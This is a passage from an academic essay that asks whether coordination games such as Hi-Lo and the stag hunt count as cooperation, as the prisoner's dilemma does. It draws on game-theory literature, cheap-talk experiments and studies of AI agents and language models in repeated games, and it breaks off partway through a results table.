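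On Regan's account, cooperators share a goal, understand the situation, and know that the others do too. They need not work through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, but a false one can prevent cooperation, as when Poof wrongly thinks that Whiff considers him selfish. Each must then do the right act. These conditions resemble those for shared intention, though Whiff and Poof can meet them without planning together.

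When Regan analysed cooperation, he added to the example the assumption that self-interest directs each agent not to push, whatever the other does. A defender of the narrow view could point to this temptation, but only some of the failures Regan described depend on it. In one of them, Poof means well but misreads the situation and believes that the best result comes if neither pushes. He leaves his button alone, counting on Whiff to do the same, and the best Whiff can then do is leave his alone too. They end up with 6, though neither has given in to temptation.

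Regan also foresaw the objection that he had analysed coordination and called it cooperation. He conceded that his definition might be too narrow, because it requires a shared goal. Two people who resist temptation in a real prisoner's dilemma may have different goals, and some of us would surely say that they had cooperated. He thought that a slight extension might bring them in, since they at least share the dilemma, but he didn't insist on it. He preferred "co-operation" because "co-ordination" suggested to him a concern with which buttons people push, and he wanted to stress their motives and their awareness of each other. He admitted that no word was "incontestably the right one". So Regan was sure that agents with a common goal could cooperate and had to stretch his definition to include the prisoners, whereas people who reserve the word for resisting temptation start with the prisoners.

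Regan also argued from agreements. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree to push, but neither does. Each can say that pushing alone would have made things worse. Each had a reason to keep the agreement only if he expected the other to keep it. Regan concluded that people often need to cooperate, in his sense, before an agreement is useful to them. If he is right, even the two traders face a coordination problem as well as a temptation to defect. But this is weaker support than it seems for the claim that coordinating is already cooperating, because a part of cooperation need not itself be cooperation.

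### Asking "what should we do?"

The theory of team reasoning, which Sugden and Bacharach developed, is an attempt to say how the footballers escape the circle. Player A might reason like this:

1. B and I are a pair, and we want to score.
2. Of the four things we could do between us, right-right gives an 11% chance, left-left gives 10%, and the other two give none.
3. Right-right is therefore the best plan, and no other plan is as good.
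4. My part in that plan is to pass right.
5. B is reasoning in the same way, so I will pass right.

*Theories of Team Agency* treats team reasoning as a schema, in which a conclusion about what to do follows by fixed rules from premises about the situation and the agents' aims. A ranks whole plans before considering his own acts, so he can tell which plan is best without predicting B's run. But he does have to believe that B is thinking as a member of the pair. A sceptic could fairly say that the circle has moved from B's action to B's way of thinking. Nobody has shown that B must think this way, and the theory covers only what follows if he does.

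The two traders can go through the same steps. Suppose they measure what is good for the pair by adding up their payoffs. The total is 6 if both send their parcels, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Each trader concludes that the best plan is for both to send, sees that their own part is to send their parcel, and sends it. None of these steps involves temptation. If two friends who meet at the better café and two traders who keep their bargain have reasoned in the same way, it seems arbitrary to say that only the traders cooperated.

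But the theory's two founders disagree about what a team reasoner should do when her partner may not be one. In Bacharach's version, people who see the situation as a problem for "us" do whatever is best for the team, allowing for the chance that the other person doesn't see it that way. One trader sending is worth 5 to the pair and neither sending is worth only 2, so a team reasoner will send her parcel even to someone she knows will cheat, and end up with 0. She would never do anything like this in Hi-Lo, because if she knew her friend was going to the worse café, going there too would be best for the pair.

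Sugden didn't want team reasoners to be so easy to exploit. In his version, people reason as a team only if they have assurance that the others will, and only if everyone does better than they could guarantee by acting alone. A trader can guarantee herself 1 by keeping her goods, so an exchange worth 3 to each trader passes this test and being cheated fails it. But Gold and Colman point out that in Sugden's later writings any convention that passes the test can count as a solution, even if a better one exists. Meeting at the worse café passes, since it is better than anything either friend can guarantee alone. The theory therefore no longer gives them a reason to choose Hi, which was the puzzle that started the inquiry.

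Team reasoning may also be less necessary in a dilemma than Gold and Colman suggest. They claim that a prisoner's dilemma turns into Hi-Lo if each player gives equal weight to both players' payoffs, and that the players then still need team reasoning to settle on cooperating. This is wrong for the payoffs they use, which are the same as the traders'. The table gives the average of the two players' payoffs for each outcome, first for the traders and then for a harsher dilemma in which a player who sends and gets nothing back loses 5.

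| Payoff to a lone cooperator | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates | Game between players who care equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | Harmony |
| −5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hi-Lo |

In the traders' case, someone who cares equally about both payoffs does better by sending the parcel whether the other trader sends theirs (3 instead of 2.5) or not (2.5 instead of 1), so she doesn't need team reasoning and doesn't have to predict what the other will do. The same is true of Hume's farmers, and of any game in which one person gives up something to give another a larger benefit. Concern for others is therefore enough to solve many dilemmas, but no amount of it solves Hi-Lo. This difference counts against the claim that the two problems are one problem in two forms.

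In the harsher dilemma, by contrast, equal concern removes the temptation but leaves a coordination problem. Two traders who no longer want to cheat may still both keep their goods, because if only one sends a parcel, the pair is worse off than if neither does. If "cooperation" means only overcoming temptation, the traders' cooperation problem ended when they began to care about each other, even though they may still miss the same exchange.

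The argument also assumes that people use team reasoning in both games, and they may not. Someone who assumes the other player is equally likely to choose either option will choose Hi in Hi-Lo, where Hi is worth 1 on average and Lo only 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma the same person will defect, since defecting is worth 3 on average and cooperating 1.5. Experiments on coordination support each account in some settings, so we can't assume that people who find each other at the better café would also keep their bargains.

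### Where Gauthier drew the line

Gauthier had a more principled reason for separating the two problems. In a note to *Coordination* (1975), he wrote that he didn't find it fully satisfactory to equate being rational with maximizing one's own utility, but that the faults of this idea don't show up in anything as simple as coordination. To deal with Hi-Lo, he added only the Principle of Coordination, which he also used for the two London stations. As Sugden states the principle in his 1993 paper, if every player prefers one Nash equilibrium to all the others, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, then each player should do what leads to that equilibrium.

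This picks out right-right for the footballers. It picks out nothing for the traders, because in their only equilibrium neither sends a parcel, and both would prefer an exchange. Gauthier's boundary therefore corresponds to whether the best joint outcome is an equilibrium, which it is in Hi-Lo but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

He later proposed a different kind of rationality for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted a "straightforward maximizer", who always makes the best reply to what others do, with a "constrained maximizer". The constrained maximizer works out what joint plan the players would have agreed on if they had bargained rationally, and does her part in it as long as she is assured that the others will do theirs. She defects if she knows the other player is a cheat.

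Gauthier argued that a person can benefit from being a constrained maximizer, even though she would gain more each time by breaking faith. Suppose half the people in a town are constrained maximizers and half are straightforward ones, and they meet in random pairs to play the traders' game. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other 90% of the time and exchange goods; otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 10% of the time. The constrained maximizers then average 1.85 and the straightforward ones 1.20. If both rates are 50% instead, the constrained maximizers average 1.25 and the straightforward ones 2.00. Constrained maximizers do better in this town only if people are fairly easy to read, which Gauthier called being "translucent". It also helps if many of their neighbours are constrained maximizers.

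Morton (2001), in *Psychology for Cooperators*, tested this idea with a story that Gauthier had adapted from Hume. Tom and Dave own neighbouring farms, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Dave's crop is ready a month before Tom's. Dave has been offered a professorship in Hawaii, so this harvest will be his last. Gauthier holds that it is rational for Dave to promise his help and to give it a month later, because he will still be better off than if he had promised nothing.

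Suppose Tom accepts all of this. Morton wrote that in Tom's place he would still lie awake the night before his harvest, because Dave might work out that he would do better by staying at home, and do so even if it is irrational. When Gauthier weakened the link between what is rational and what turns out best for a person, he also weakened the link between thinking that an act is rational and expecting someone to do it. Tom would sleep better if he knew something about Dave's character, such as whether he would be ashamed to break his word. This worry doesn't arise in Hi-Lo. If a friend who understands the game says she will be at the better café, we have no reason to wonder whether she might gain by being somewhere else.

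### Should the line go?

Sugden argued in 2016 that Gauthier should have dropped his distinction between coordination and cooperation and applied constrained maximization to both. One of his reasons was that the Principle of Coordination isn't a principle of individual rationality, because it prescribes how the players, as a group, can do well together.

He imagines a book that recommends a choice to every player in every game, and that everyone has read and trusts. If the book recommends an equilibrium, each reader does best to follow it, provided the others do. But a book that told the footballers to go left would be just as self-fulfilling as one that told them to go right. The only further ground for saying that the true book recommends right is that right is better for the two of them. If individual reasoning can't guarantee the best result in Hi-Lo, then Hi-Lo resembles the market failures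 for which Gauthier thought people needed cooperative reasoning. Any sensible bargain between the footballers would be to go right.

This part of the argument seems to show that Gauthier relied on joint reasoning where he claimed to do without it. But it doesn't show that the traders need only what the footballers need, as we can see by asking what happens once a player is certain that the other will do their part.

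In Hi-Lo, someone who has this certainty can stop thinking about the team, because self-interest will lead her to the right café. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone with the same certainty could get 2 more by defecting, so team reasoning requires a sacrifice from her that it never requires in Hi-Lo.

Sugden could reply that nobody makes a sacrifice in his version of the theory, since each trader gets 3 from the exchange and would have had 1 without it. That gain is a good reason to want to live among people who keep their bargains. But a trader who already has the other's parcel is choosing between 3 for keeping the bargain and 5 for breaking it.

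The rest of Sugden's case has the same problem. He points out that Schelling defended the use of focal points on practical grounds: it is good advice for each person given how others already behave, it gets better as more people follow it, and everyone does better if all follow it than if none do. Sugden is right that Gauthier's defence of constrained maximization has the same form. But following Schelling's advice benefits people in each separate game, whereas constrained maximization benefits them only as a lasting disposition that others can detect. When people in the imaginary town became hard to read, the honest ones fell behind. Two strangers who can't read each other's faces can still gain by both going to the station clock, if each expects the other to be there.

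Some psychologists think people solve Hi-Lo by asking what they would have agreed on if they could have talked. This explanation has a similar weakness, because, as Gold and Colman object, a bargain nobody made gives nobody a reason to act. The objection matters less in Hi-Lo, where people only want to match and can use any clue they share, including an imagined bargain, as a focal point. In a dilemma, a clue about what the other trader expects doesn't remove a trader's gain from cheating, so an imagined promise would have to bind her as a real one does.

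The sacrifice objection therefore shows that there is a difference worth marking, since cooperation in a dilemma demands something extra. But it falls well short of establishing the narrow view, because we don't usually exclude easy cases from a kind just because hard cases demand more. For example, we count an honest answer over breakfast as telling the truth, even though telling the truth under threat takes courage.

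How much extra it demands depends partly on whether people can be reasoned into thinking as a team. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that if it would be good for people to act as a collective, it is irrational for them not to take part. Sugden doubted this in 1993 because he thought we can't ask what it is rational to choose until we have said whether one person or the group is choosing. Gold and Colman also doubt that reasoning about means and ends could ever show that someone should identify with a group, and they think the case for doing so is more likely to be moral. If they are right, a player who refuses to think in terms of "we" makes no mistake in reasoning in either game. But a footballer who refuses risks losing the goal that he and his teammate both want, while a trader who refuses may come out ahead. So it is not surprising that nearly everyone in experiments chooses Hi, whereas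 in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma many people cooperate and many do not.

The Hi-Lo argument may cover fewer cases than supporters of the broad view want, because it works best for people who have no settled pattern to rely on, such as the footballers or the two agencies without a date. Once a team has gone right every week for a season, A can predict B's run from habit and pass right for his own reasons. Drivers on a road where everyone already keeps right can likewise pass safely without thinking as a pair. Anyone who says these drivers cooperate has to rely on the joint gain alone. But Whiff and Poof also reach the joint gain when Poof pushes out of muddled selfishness, and Regan had good reason to deny that they cooperated.

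## Where do the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes belong?

The narrow and broad views of cooperation agree about the traders, who are tempted to cheat, but disagree about Hi-Lo, where both friends want the same thing. The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes are harder to place. A stag hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who stays, but he goes hungry if his partner deserts him. The couple choosing between the fight and the ballet both want to meet, but each wants the other to give way.

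Writers on cooperation sort games by whether they contain a temptation to defect, whether they are social dilemmas, and whether the players' interests conflict. Each criterion groups the games differently.

### Greed and fear

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses Michael Macy and Andreas Flache's test for a social dilemma, which Long later adopted. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

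The temptation to defect is the same as greed, so a game can be a social dilemma without it. The table applies the test to all five games. In the battle of the sexes, "cooperate" means going to the event the other person prefers, so R = 0, T = 2, S = 1 and P = 0.

| Game | R > P | R > S | 2R > T + S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Social dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | no | yes | yes | −1 | 1 | no |
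| Hi-Lo | yes | yes | yes | −2 | 1 | yes, through fear |
| Stag hunt | yes | yes | yes | −1 | 3 | yes, through fear |
| Battle of the sexes | no | no | no | 2 | −1 | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 | yes, through both |

The stag hunt qualifies as a social dilemma through fear alone, as Hi-Lo does. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides research on learning agents into two branches, one where a team shares a single reward and one where agents have mixed motives, and discusses social dilemmas in the second. Two programs that received the same reward for meeting at the better café would belong to the first branch, yet their game would be a social dilemma under the inequalities.

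A looser definition gives the same result. Stark (2010) describes a social dilemma as a situation with an equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. Lo-Lo is such an equilibrium. To keep Hi-Lo out, a theorist would have to add a condition about how the players' payoffs differ.

The battle of the sexes fails the test because a single round offers no mutual cooperation worth having. Repeated rounds do, because the couple can take turns. In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Ioannou and Romero (2014) simulated players who learned which strategies to use in repeated games. The most common pair of strategies in the battle of the sexes alternated between the two equilibria, and Ioannou and Romero called it cooperative.

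Leibo and colleagues would allow this move, since they treat cooperation as a property of a policy, a rule for acting over time, rather than of a single choice. In one of their games, two agents gather apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. A policy counts as defection if the agent following it fires often enough, so the researchers have to choose a cut-off.

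The type of game can also depend on which policies the players choose between. Suppose each member of the couple can either take turns on a fixed schedule or insist on their own favourite every week. Two turn-takers average 1.5 each. If one takes turns and the other insists, they meet every second week, so the insister averages 1 and the turn-taker 0.5. Two insisters never meet, so each gets 0. Taking turns is therefore better whatever the other does, and the game is harmony. But if a turn-taker gives in permanently as soon as the other insists, the insister averages 2 instead of 1.5, and the game contains greed again.

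### What does a stag hunter have to fear?

With Skyrms's payoffs, hunting stag pays only if the partner's chance of doing the same is at least 3/4, because a hunter gains 1 (R − T) if his partner joins him and loses 3 (P − S) if he doesn't. The same reasoning gives a threshold for any game with fear and no greed, where *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates:

*p* must be at least (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

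In Hi-Lo this comes to 1/3. Game theorists call hare-hare the risk-dominant equilibrium because a player would hunt hare if the other seemed equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

The threshold depends on the exact payoffs, not just the kind of game. In the stag hunt that Leibo and colleagues use, two hare hunters get only 1 each, and a stag hunter needs just an even chance that his partner will join him. In symmetric games like Hi-Lo, where both players get the same payoff in every cell, T equals S, and since R is larger than P, the threshold is always below one half. They can still fail to coordinate, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice will choose the better option. A threshold of 3/4 is possible only because a hare hunter still eats when his partner hunts stag alone and goes hungry.

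Even so, "fear" may be too strong a word. A partner's only reason to desert a stag hunt is the worry that he will be left alone himself. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* raises this problem about an experiment by Simpson with a game that had fear but no greed. Simpson wanted to test whether men defect out of greed and women out of fear, and the results supported only the claim about greed. According to the paper, the players felt no fear because neither risked being exploited. It proposed a game in which the two players have different payoffs, which creates that risk, and laboratory studies with the new game supported the claim about fear as well.

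The stag hunt can illustrate the change. If the second hunter got 5 instead of 3 by taking hares while the first waited for the stag, he would do better with hares whatever the first hunter did. The first hunter's payoffs would be the same as before, but he would have good reason to expect the second to desert him. In the ordinary stag hunt, he has only the other hunter's doubts to worry about, just as the friends in Hi-Lo have only each other's.

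### Two definitions of common interest

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, distinguish two meanings of "common interest". A game has common payoffs if all players get the same amount in each cell. It has common interests if both players prefer the same pair of payoffs to every other pair in the table. Aumann and Sorin also mention a stricter condition that other theorists had used, under which only one combination of choices may lead to the best result.

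| Game | Common payoffs | Common interests | Only one way to reach the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | yes | yes (1, 1) | no |
| Hi-Lo | yes | yes (2, 2) | yes |
| Stag hunt | no | yes (4, 4) | yes |
| Battle of the sexes | no | no | no single best result |
| Prisoner's dilemma | no | no | no single best result |

Aumann and Sorin's wider definition groups the stag hunt with Hi-Lo, and the battle of the sexes with the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's graph puts the stag hunt in the second group, because one hunter can eat while the other gets nothing. The classifications differ because Aumann and Sorin compare only the best outcome with each of the others, whereas Schelling compared all the outcomes with one another.

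Aumann and Sorin held that players with common interests can still face a problem of cooperation. They called an outcome cooperative if it is Pareto efficient, and their first example of rational players who may fail to cooperate is Hi-Lo, with the same payoffs as the two cafés. Players who disagree about which efficient outcome is best have to compromise. Players with common interests don't, so Aumann and Sorin saw in their games "the quest for cooperation in its purest form". This is close to the opposite of the narrow view, since it treats conflict as a complication. They also renamed the moves in the prisoner's dilemma "friendly" and "greedy", partly because "defect" suggests going back on an agreement that the players may never have made.

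Aumann and Sorin wanted to find conditions under which rational players must cooperate. In their model, two players repeat a game many times. Each is nearly sure that the other is rational, but allows a small chance that the other is an automaton with a fixed rule and a short memory. The possible automata must include, for each action, one that always plays it. Aumann and Sorin proved that if the game has common interests, it has equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and all such equilibria give both players close to the best possible payoff.

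The stag hunt shows roughly why. Suppose two hunters are stuck hunting hares. One of them could imitate an automaton that always hunts stag. Once his partner worked out what sort of automaton it was, the partner would do best by hunting stag too, so two rational hunters can't stay stuck hunting hares.

In the battle of the sexes, each player could try the same trick by imitating an automaton that always goes to that player's favourite event. Either could force the other to come along, but both can't succeed at once, and Aumann and Sorin showed that an equilibrium of this kind then need not exist. The trick also fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to an automaton that always cooperates is to defect.

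The short memory matters even when payoffs are identical. Aumann and Sorin describe a game in which both players get 3 from the best joint choice and 2 from the second best. Suppose both are getting 2 and one switches to her part in the best plan. The other may worry that she is an automaton that will ruin every later round if he ever follows her. If he thinks this likely enough, he won't follow, so she has no reason to switch. Suspicion then keeps both at 2, even though neither could ever profit from the other's loss.

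### Can a hunter believe a promise?

Myerson thought that stag hunters could escape the worse equilibrium by affirming their friendship. Aumann disputed this for some stag hunts in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using these payoffs:

| Aumann's stag hunt | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who plans to hunt stag wants his partner to do the same. A hunter who plans to hunt hares also wants his partner to hunt stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. Both would therefore promise to hunt stag, so their partner can't tell from the promise what they plan to do. Aumann concluded that an agreement on the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

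The argument doesn't apply to every stag hunt. With the payoffs Skyrms uses, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so he gains nothing by lying. In Hi-Lo, a friend who is going to the worse café wants to be believed when she says so.

Aumann's argument also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, since a trader who means to cheat would still like to receive a parcel. But the two games differ once a promise is believed. A hunter who expects his partner to believe him gets 9 by keeping his word and 8 by breaking it, while a trader who expects to be believed gets 3 by keeping hers and 5 by breaking it. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a message self-committing if it gives the sender a reason to carry it out once the other person believes it. They took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to get the hunters to choose the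 stag.

Messages helped players coordinate in an experiment that Russell Cooper and his co-authors reported in *Communication in coordination games* (1992), but the experiment doesn't test Aumann's argument. Each player got 1,000 points if both chose the risky option. A player who chose the safe option got 800 whatever the other did, so nobody had a reason to lie. According to Charness's *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998), pairs reached the better equilibrium 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce a choice, and 90% when both could.

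*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports the missing comparison, run with 160 people in Manchester. One game had Cooper's payoffs. In the other, the safe choice paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if the partner also played safe. Players met a new partner in each of ten rounds, and in half the sessions both players announced their intentions before choosing.

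| | Safe choice always pays the same | Safe choice pays more if the partner takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the risk, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both take the risk, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Risky choices after both have announced them | over 96% | under 50% |

People made much the same announcements in both games, but they followed through on them far less often in the second. Messages in the second game also raised the share of mismatched pairs from 27% to 47%. The second game was a little riskier, with a threshold of 87.5% instead of 80%, but this can't explain much of the gap, because people played the two games almost identically when they couldn't send messages.

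Charness found the opposite in Barcelona, also with payoffs that fit Aumann's argument. Only one player in each pair sent a message. After a promise to take the risk, the receiver took it in 297 of 315 cases, and the senders kept their word just as often. Without messages, only 35% of choices were risky. When players knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the message, they no longer coordinated reliably, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. Farrell had predicted that the order would matter. Someone who has already chosen hares can use the message only to influence the partner, while someone who hasn't chosen yet may still decide to keep a promise.

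The two experiments differ in how many people sent messages and in who took part, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma as a control. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but players defected in 90% of all choices. The stag hunters had the same incentive to promise, but keeping the promise could also be in their interest. So talk can achieve less when there is a temptation to defect, even where Aumann's argument applies to both games.

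In the battle of the sexes, one person talking can work better than two. If only the man speaks, he can say "fight", and the woman does best to join him. If both speak at once and each names their own favourite, they still haven't settled where to go. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, found that players reached an equilibrium significantly more often with messages, and that messages from one player helped more than messages from both. In the stag hunt, messages from both often work better, since each hunter wants to hear that the other has no doubts. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, modelled people who reason only a few steps ahead and similarly found that letting both players talk raises payoffs in some games and lowers them in others.

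### How much of each game is conflict?

We can ask how much common interest and how much conflict each game contains, rather than sorting games into categories. One way is to split each cell of the payoff table into two parts. The common part is the average of the two payoffs, and both players receive it. The competing part is half the difference between them, which one player gains and the other loses. If one trader cheats and gets 5 while the other gets 0, both parts are 2.5, so the cheater gets 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 and the other trader gets 2.5 − 2.5 = 0.

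| Game | Common part | Competing part |
|---|---|---|
| Matching and Hi-Lo | the whole game | 0 in every cell |
| Stag hunt | 4 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare, 1.5 otherwise | 1.5 from the lone stag hunter to the lone hare hunter |
| Battle of the sexes | 1.5 if they meet, 0 if they don't | 0.5 to whoever gets their favourite |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does, 1 if neither does | 2.5 from the lone cooperator to the lone defector |

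The common part is the game two people would play if they cared equally about both payoffs. For the traders, that game is harmony, so all the difficulty comes from the competing part. The competing part makes defecting worth 2.5 more whatever the other trader does, which outweighs the common part's incentive to cooperate.

The stag hunt's common part still has two equilibria, so even without the conflict the hunters would have a coordination problem, though an easier one. A hunter who considered only the common part would go for the stag if he thought his partner was more than 3/8 likely to do so, compared with 3/4 in the real game. Conflict therefore accounts for half of the confidence he needs, although he is never tempted to desert.

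In the battle of the sexes, the common part is pure matching. If the couple cared equally about each other's evening, they would be in the same position as the drivers, with two equally good ways to meet. The competing part is small, at 0.5, but Crawford and his colleagues found in their skyscraper experiment that even a tiny preference can keep people from matching when they would otherwise do so easily.

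This way of splitting a game assumes that the two players' payoffs are comparable. Game theorists usually treat the units as arbitrary, because doubling all of one player's payoffs changes none of that player's choices, but the doubling does change the split. If we double the woman's payoffs, the fight is worth 2 to each of them, and the ballet is worth 1 to him and 4 to her. The averages are then 2 and 2.5, so the common part changes from matching to Hi-Lo. Doubling one friend's payoffs in the café game would also create a competing part, even though the friends have no conflict.

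So the split makes sense when payoffs are sums of money, or when we have some other reason to think that a point is worth the same to both players. The definition of common payoffs depends on the same assumption. Aumann and Sorin's definition of common interests and the inequalities for greed and fear don't need it, because they only compare payoffs for the same player.

### The same incentives in different games

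Looking only at incentives, meaning what each player would gain or lose by switching alone, can miss large differences in the relations between the players. In the case of Hume's farmers, a farmer who stays at home saves himself 1, whether or not his neighbour helps him. Two other games have the same incentives but very different relations between the players.

| Game | Both help | Only one helps | Neither helps |
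|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's farmers | 2 each | −1 to the helper, 3 to the other | 0 each |
| Pure common interest | 0 each | 1 each | 2 each |
| Pure conflict | 0 each | −1 to the helper, 1 to the other | 0 each |

In every row, a player gains exactly 1 by not helping, so someone who looked only at his own gains from switching would act the same way in all three games. But staying at home leaves his neighbour 3 worse off in the first row, and in the second it is the best thing he could do for his neighbour. A player's own incentives don't measure how his choice affects the other player.

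Game theorists call a game a potential game if its incentives match those of a game in which everyone gets the same payoff. The traders' dilemma is a potential game because its incentives match those of a shared-payoff game worth 0 if both traders send their parcels, 2 if only one does, and 3 if neither does. In both games, a trader who switches from sending to keeping gains 2 if the other sends and 1 if the other keeps. Teng shows in *Schelling Point as a Refinement of Nash Equilibrium* that the prisoner's dilemma also has the same best replies as a game of pure conflict, though with the traders' payoffs the size of the gains can't match exactly.

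The stag hunt has the same incentives as a shared-payoff game worth 1 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. That game is Hi-Lo with the labels reversed, so hare is the better equilibrium. The threshold for hunting stag is 3/4 in both games. If we looked only at the incentives, we would conclude that the hunters have identical interests and should both hunt hare.

All five games are potential games, so we can't use this test to distinguish the drivers from the traders. We also need to know how each player's choice affects the other. We need this information for the narrow view too. In the second row of the table, a player who stays at home gains 1 even if his neighbour helps, but it would be odd to call this a temptation to let the neighbour down.

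### When there is more than one way to cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt each have one outcome that the players would call cooperation, but the battle of the sexes has two. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* that research on learning agents has neglected games like the battle of the sexes because it concentrates on social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome.

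They imagine developers who separately train AI agents to act for them. Each developer may have a reasonable idea of what makes a joint outcome good, such as the highest total payoff or the most equal payoffs. A game is a mixed-motive coordination problem if two such standards lead to different equilibria and an agent following one does badly with an agent following the other.

Their example is a lopsided battle of the sexes in which two players choose between two concerts. If they meet at the Bach concert, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If they meet at the Stravinsky concert, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. Meeting at Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, but meeting at Stravinsky gives equal shares. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mutual cooperation gives both the highest total and equal shares.

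Stastny and colleagues trained agents to play the concert game repeatedly, using a method in which an agent cooperates on a chosen outcome and punishes a partner who departs from it. Two agents trained to maximize the total payoff averaged about 3.9 and 1.0, even when they came from separate training runs. Two agents trained to avoid inequality got 2 each. When an agent of one kind played an agent of the other, both got 0, because each treated the other's attempt to cooperate as a departure from its chosen outcome and punished it.

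With another method, in which each agent accounts for how its partner will learn, agents trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. Krasner's states, with their rival technical standards, were in a similar position, except that they could negotiate.

A natural remedy is to make the agents flexible, so Stastny and colleagues let each agent announce which standards it would accept. If the agents had any standards in common, they picked one of those at random. Otherwise, each used its own preferred policy. Two flexible agents averaged payoffs of 3 and 1.5. But the first could raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the highest total, and the second could raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only equal shares. If both did this, they got nothing.

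If we count flexibility as cooperation, the battle of the sexes does have a temptation to defect, worth 1 to the first player and 0.5 to the second. The drivers' game has none. Stastny and colleagues point out that in pure coordination, an agent can announce that it will accept either option without giving its partner anything to exploit. For example, a driver who is happy to take either side loses nothing when she meets one who insists on the left.

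## Do AI systems fail differently when their interests are aligned?

Drivers who don't mind which side of the road they use still need to know which side other drivers will use. AI agents built on large language models face similar problems when several of them work on one job. If they all have the same goal, none gains by cheating, so we might expect them to fail only when they guess wrong about what the others will do. In experiments, agents do fail this way, but they also fail to pass on information they could share without losing anything.

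### When stubbornness pays

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested the same models on both kinds of problem. They used old models from 2022 and 2023, namely GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played 144 types of two-player game for ten rounds each. The researchers concluded that the models do well in the prisoner's dilemma and related games but badly in games that require coordination.

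That conclusion depends on the scoring. A model's score is its own points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour, so a model that always defects against a partner who always cooperates scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 87% on the prisoner's dilemma family, 80% on "biased" games such as the battle of the sexes, and 99% on "win–win" games, in which one outcome is best for both players. Its trouble with coordination therefore came mainly from the players' disagreement over which outcome to coordinate on.

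In both of the games that Akata and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4 was inflexible. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 8 and mutual defection pays each 5, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. When a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected for the rest of the game. In their battle of the sexes, the players prefer different options, and a match pays 10 to the player who prefers it and 7 to the other. When a scripted partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, GPT-4 chose the option that paid it more every time.

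| Ten rounds against the scripted partner | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: GPT-4 never forgives | 90 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: if GPT-4 had kept cooperating | 72 | 82 |
| Battle of the sexes: GPT-4 insists | 50 | 35 |
| Battle of the sexes: if GPT-4 had alternated too | 85 | 85 |

GPT-4 gained 18 points by refusing to forgive in one game and lost 35 by refusing to take turns in the other. The same habit looks like skill or incompetence depending on the game.

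GPT-4 could detect the alternation. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, but it still chose its favourite. It began taking turns only when the prompt told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In a trial with 195 people, those who played against this version matched more often and earned more in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and people's scores hardly changed.

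Later models differ widely in how well they coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) includes a repeated battle of the sexes between models from 2024. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o had reached a moderate level, but Llama 3.1 405B still largely failed to coordinate.

### Matching or just repeating?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on the 14 Amsterdam and 14 Nottingham questions that Bardsley and colleagues had written for people. The models got the same instructions as people did, to pick, guess or coordinate. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. The main results cover Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models from 2024 and 2025, whose weights anyone can download. An appendix adds GPT 5.4 and two Gemini models.

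Aharon and colleagues multiplied the coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, by the number of options. Random choice then scores about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

| | Pick | Coordinate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam:** people | 1.12 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| **Amsterdam:** Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| **Amsterdam:** Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
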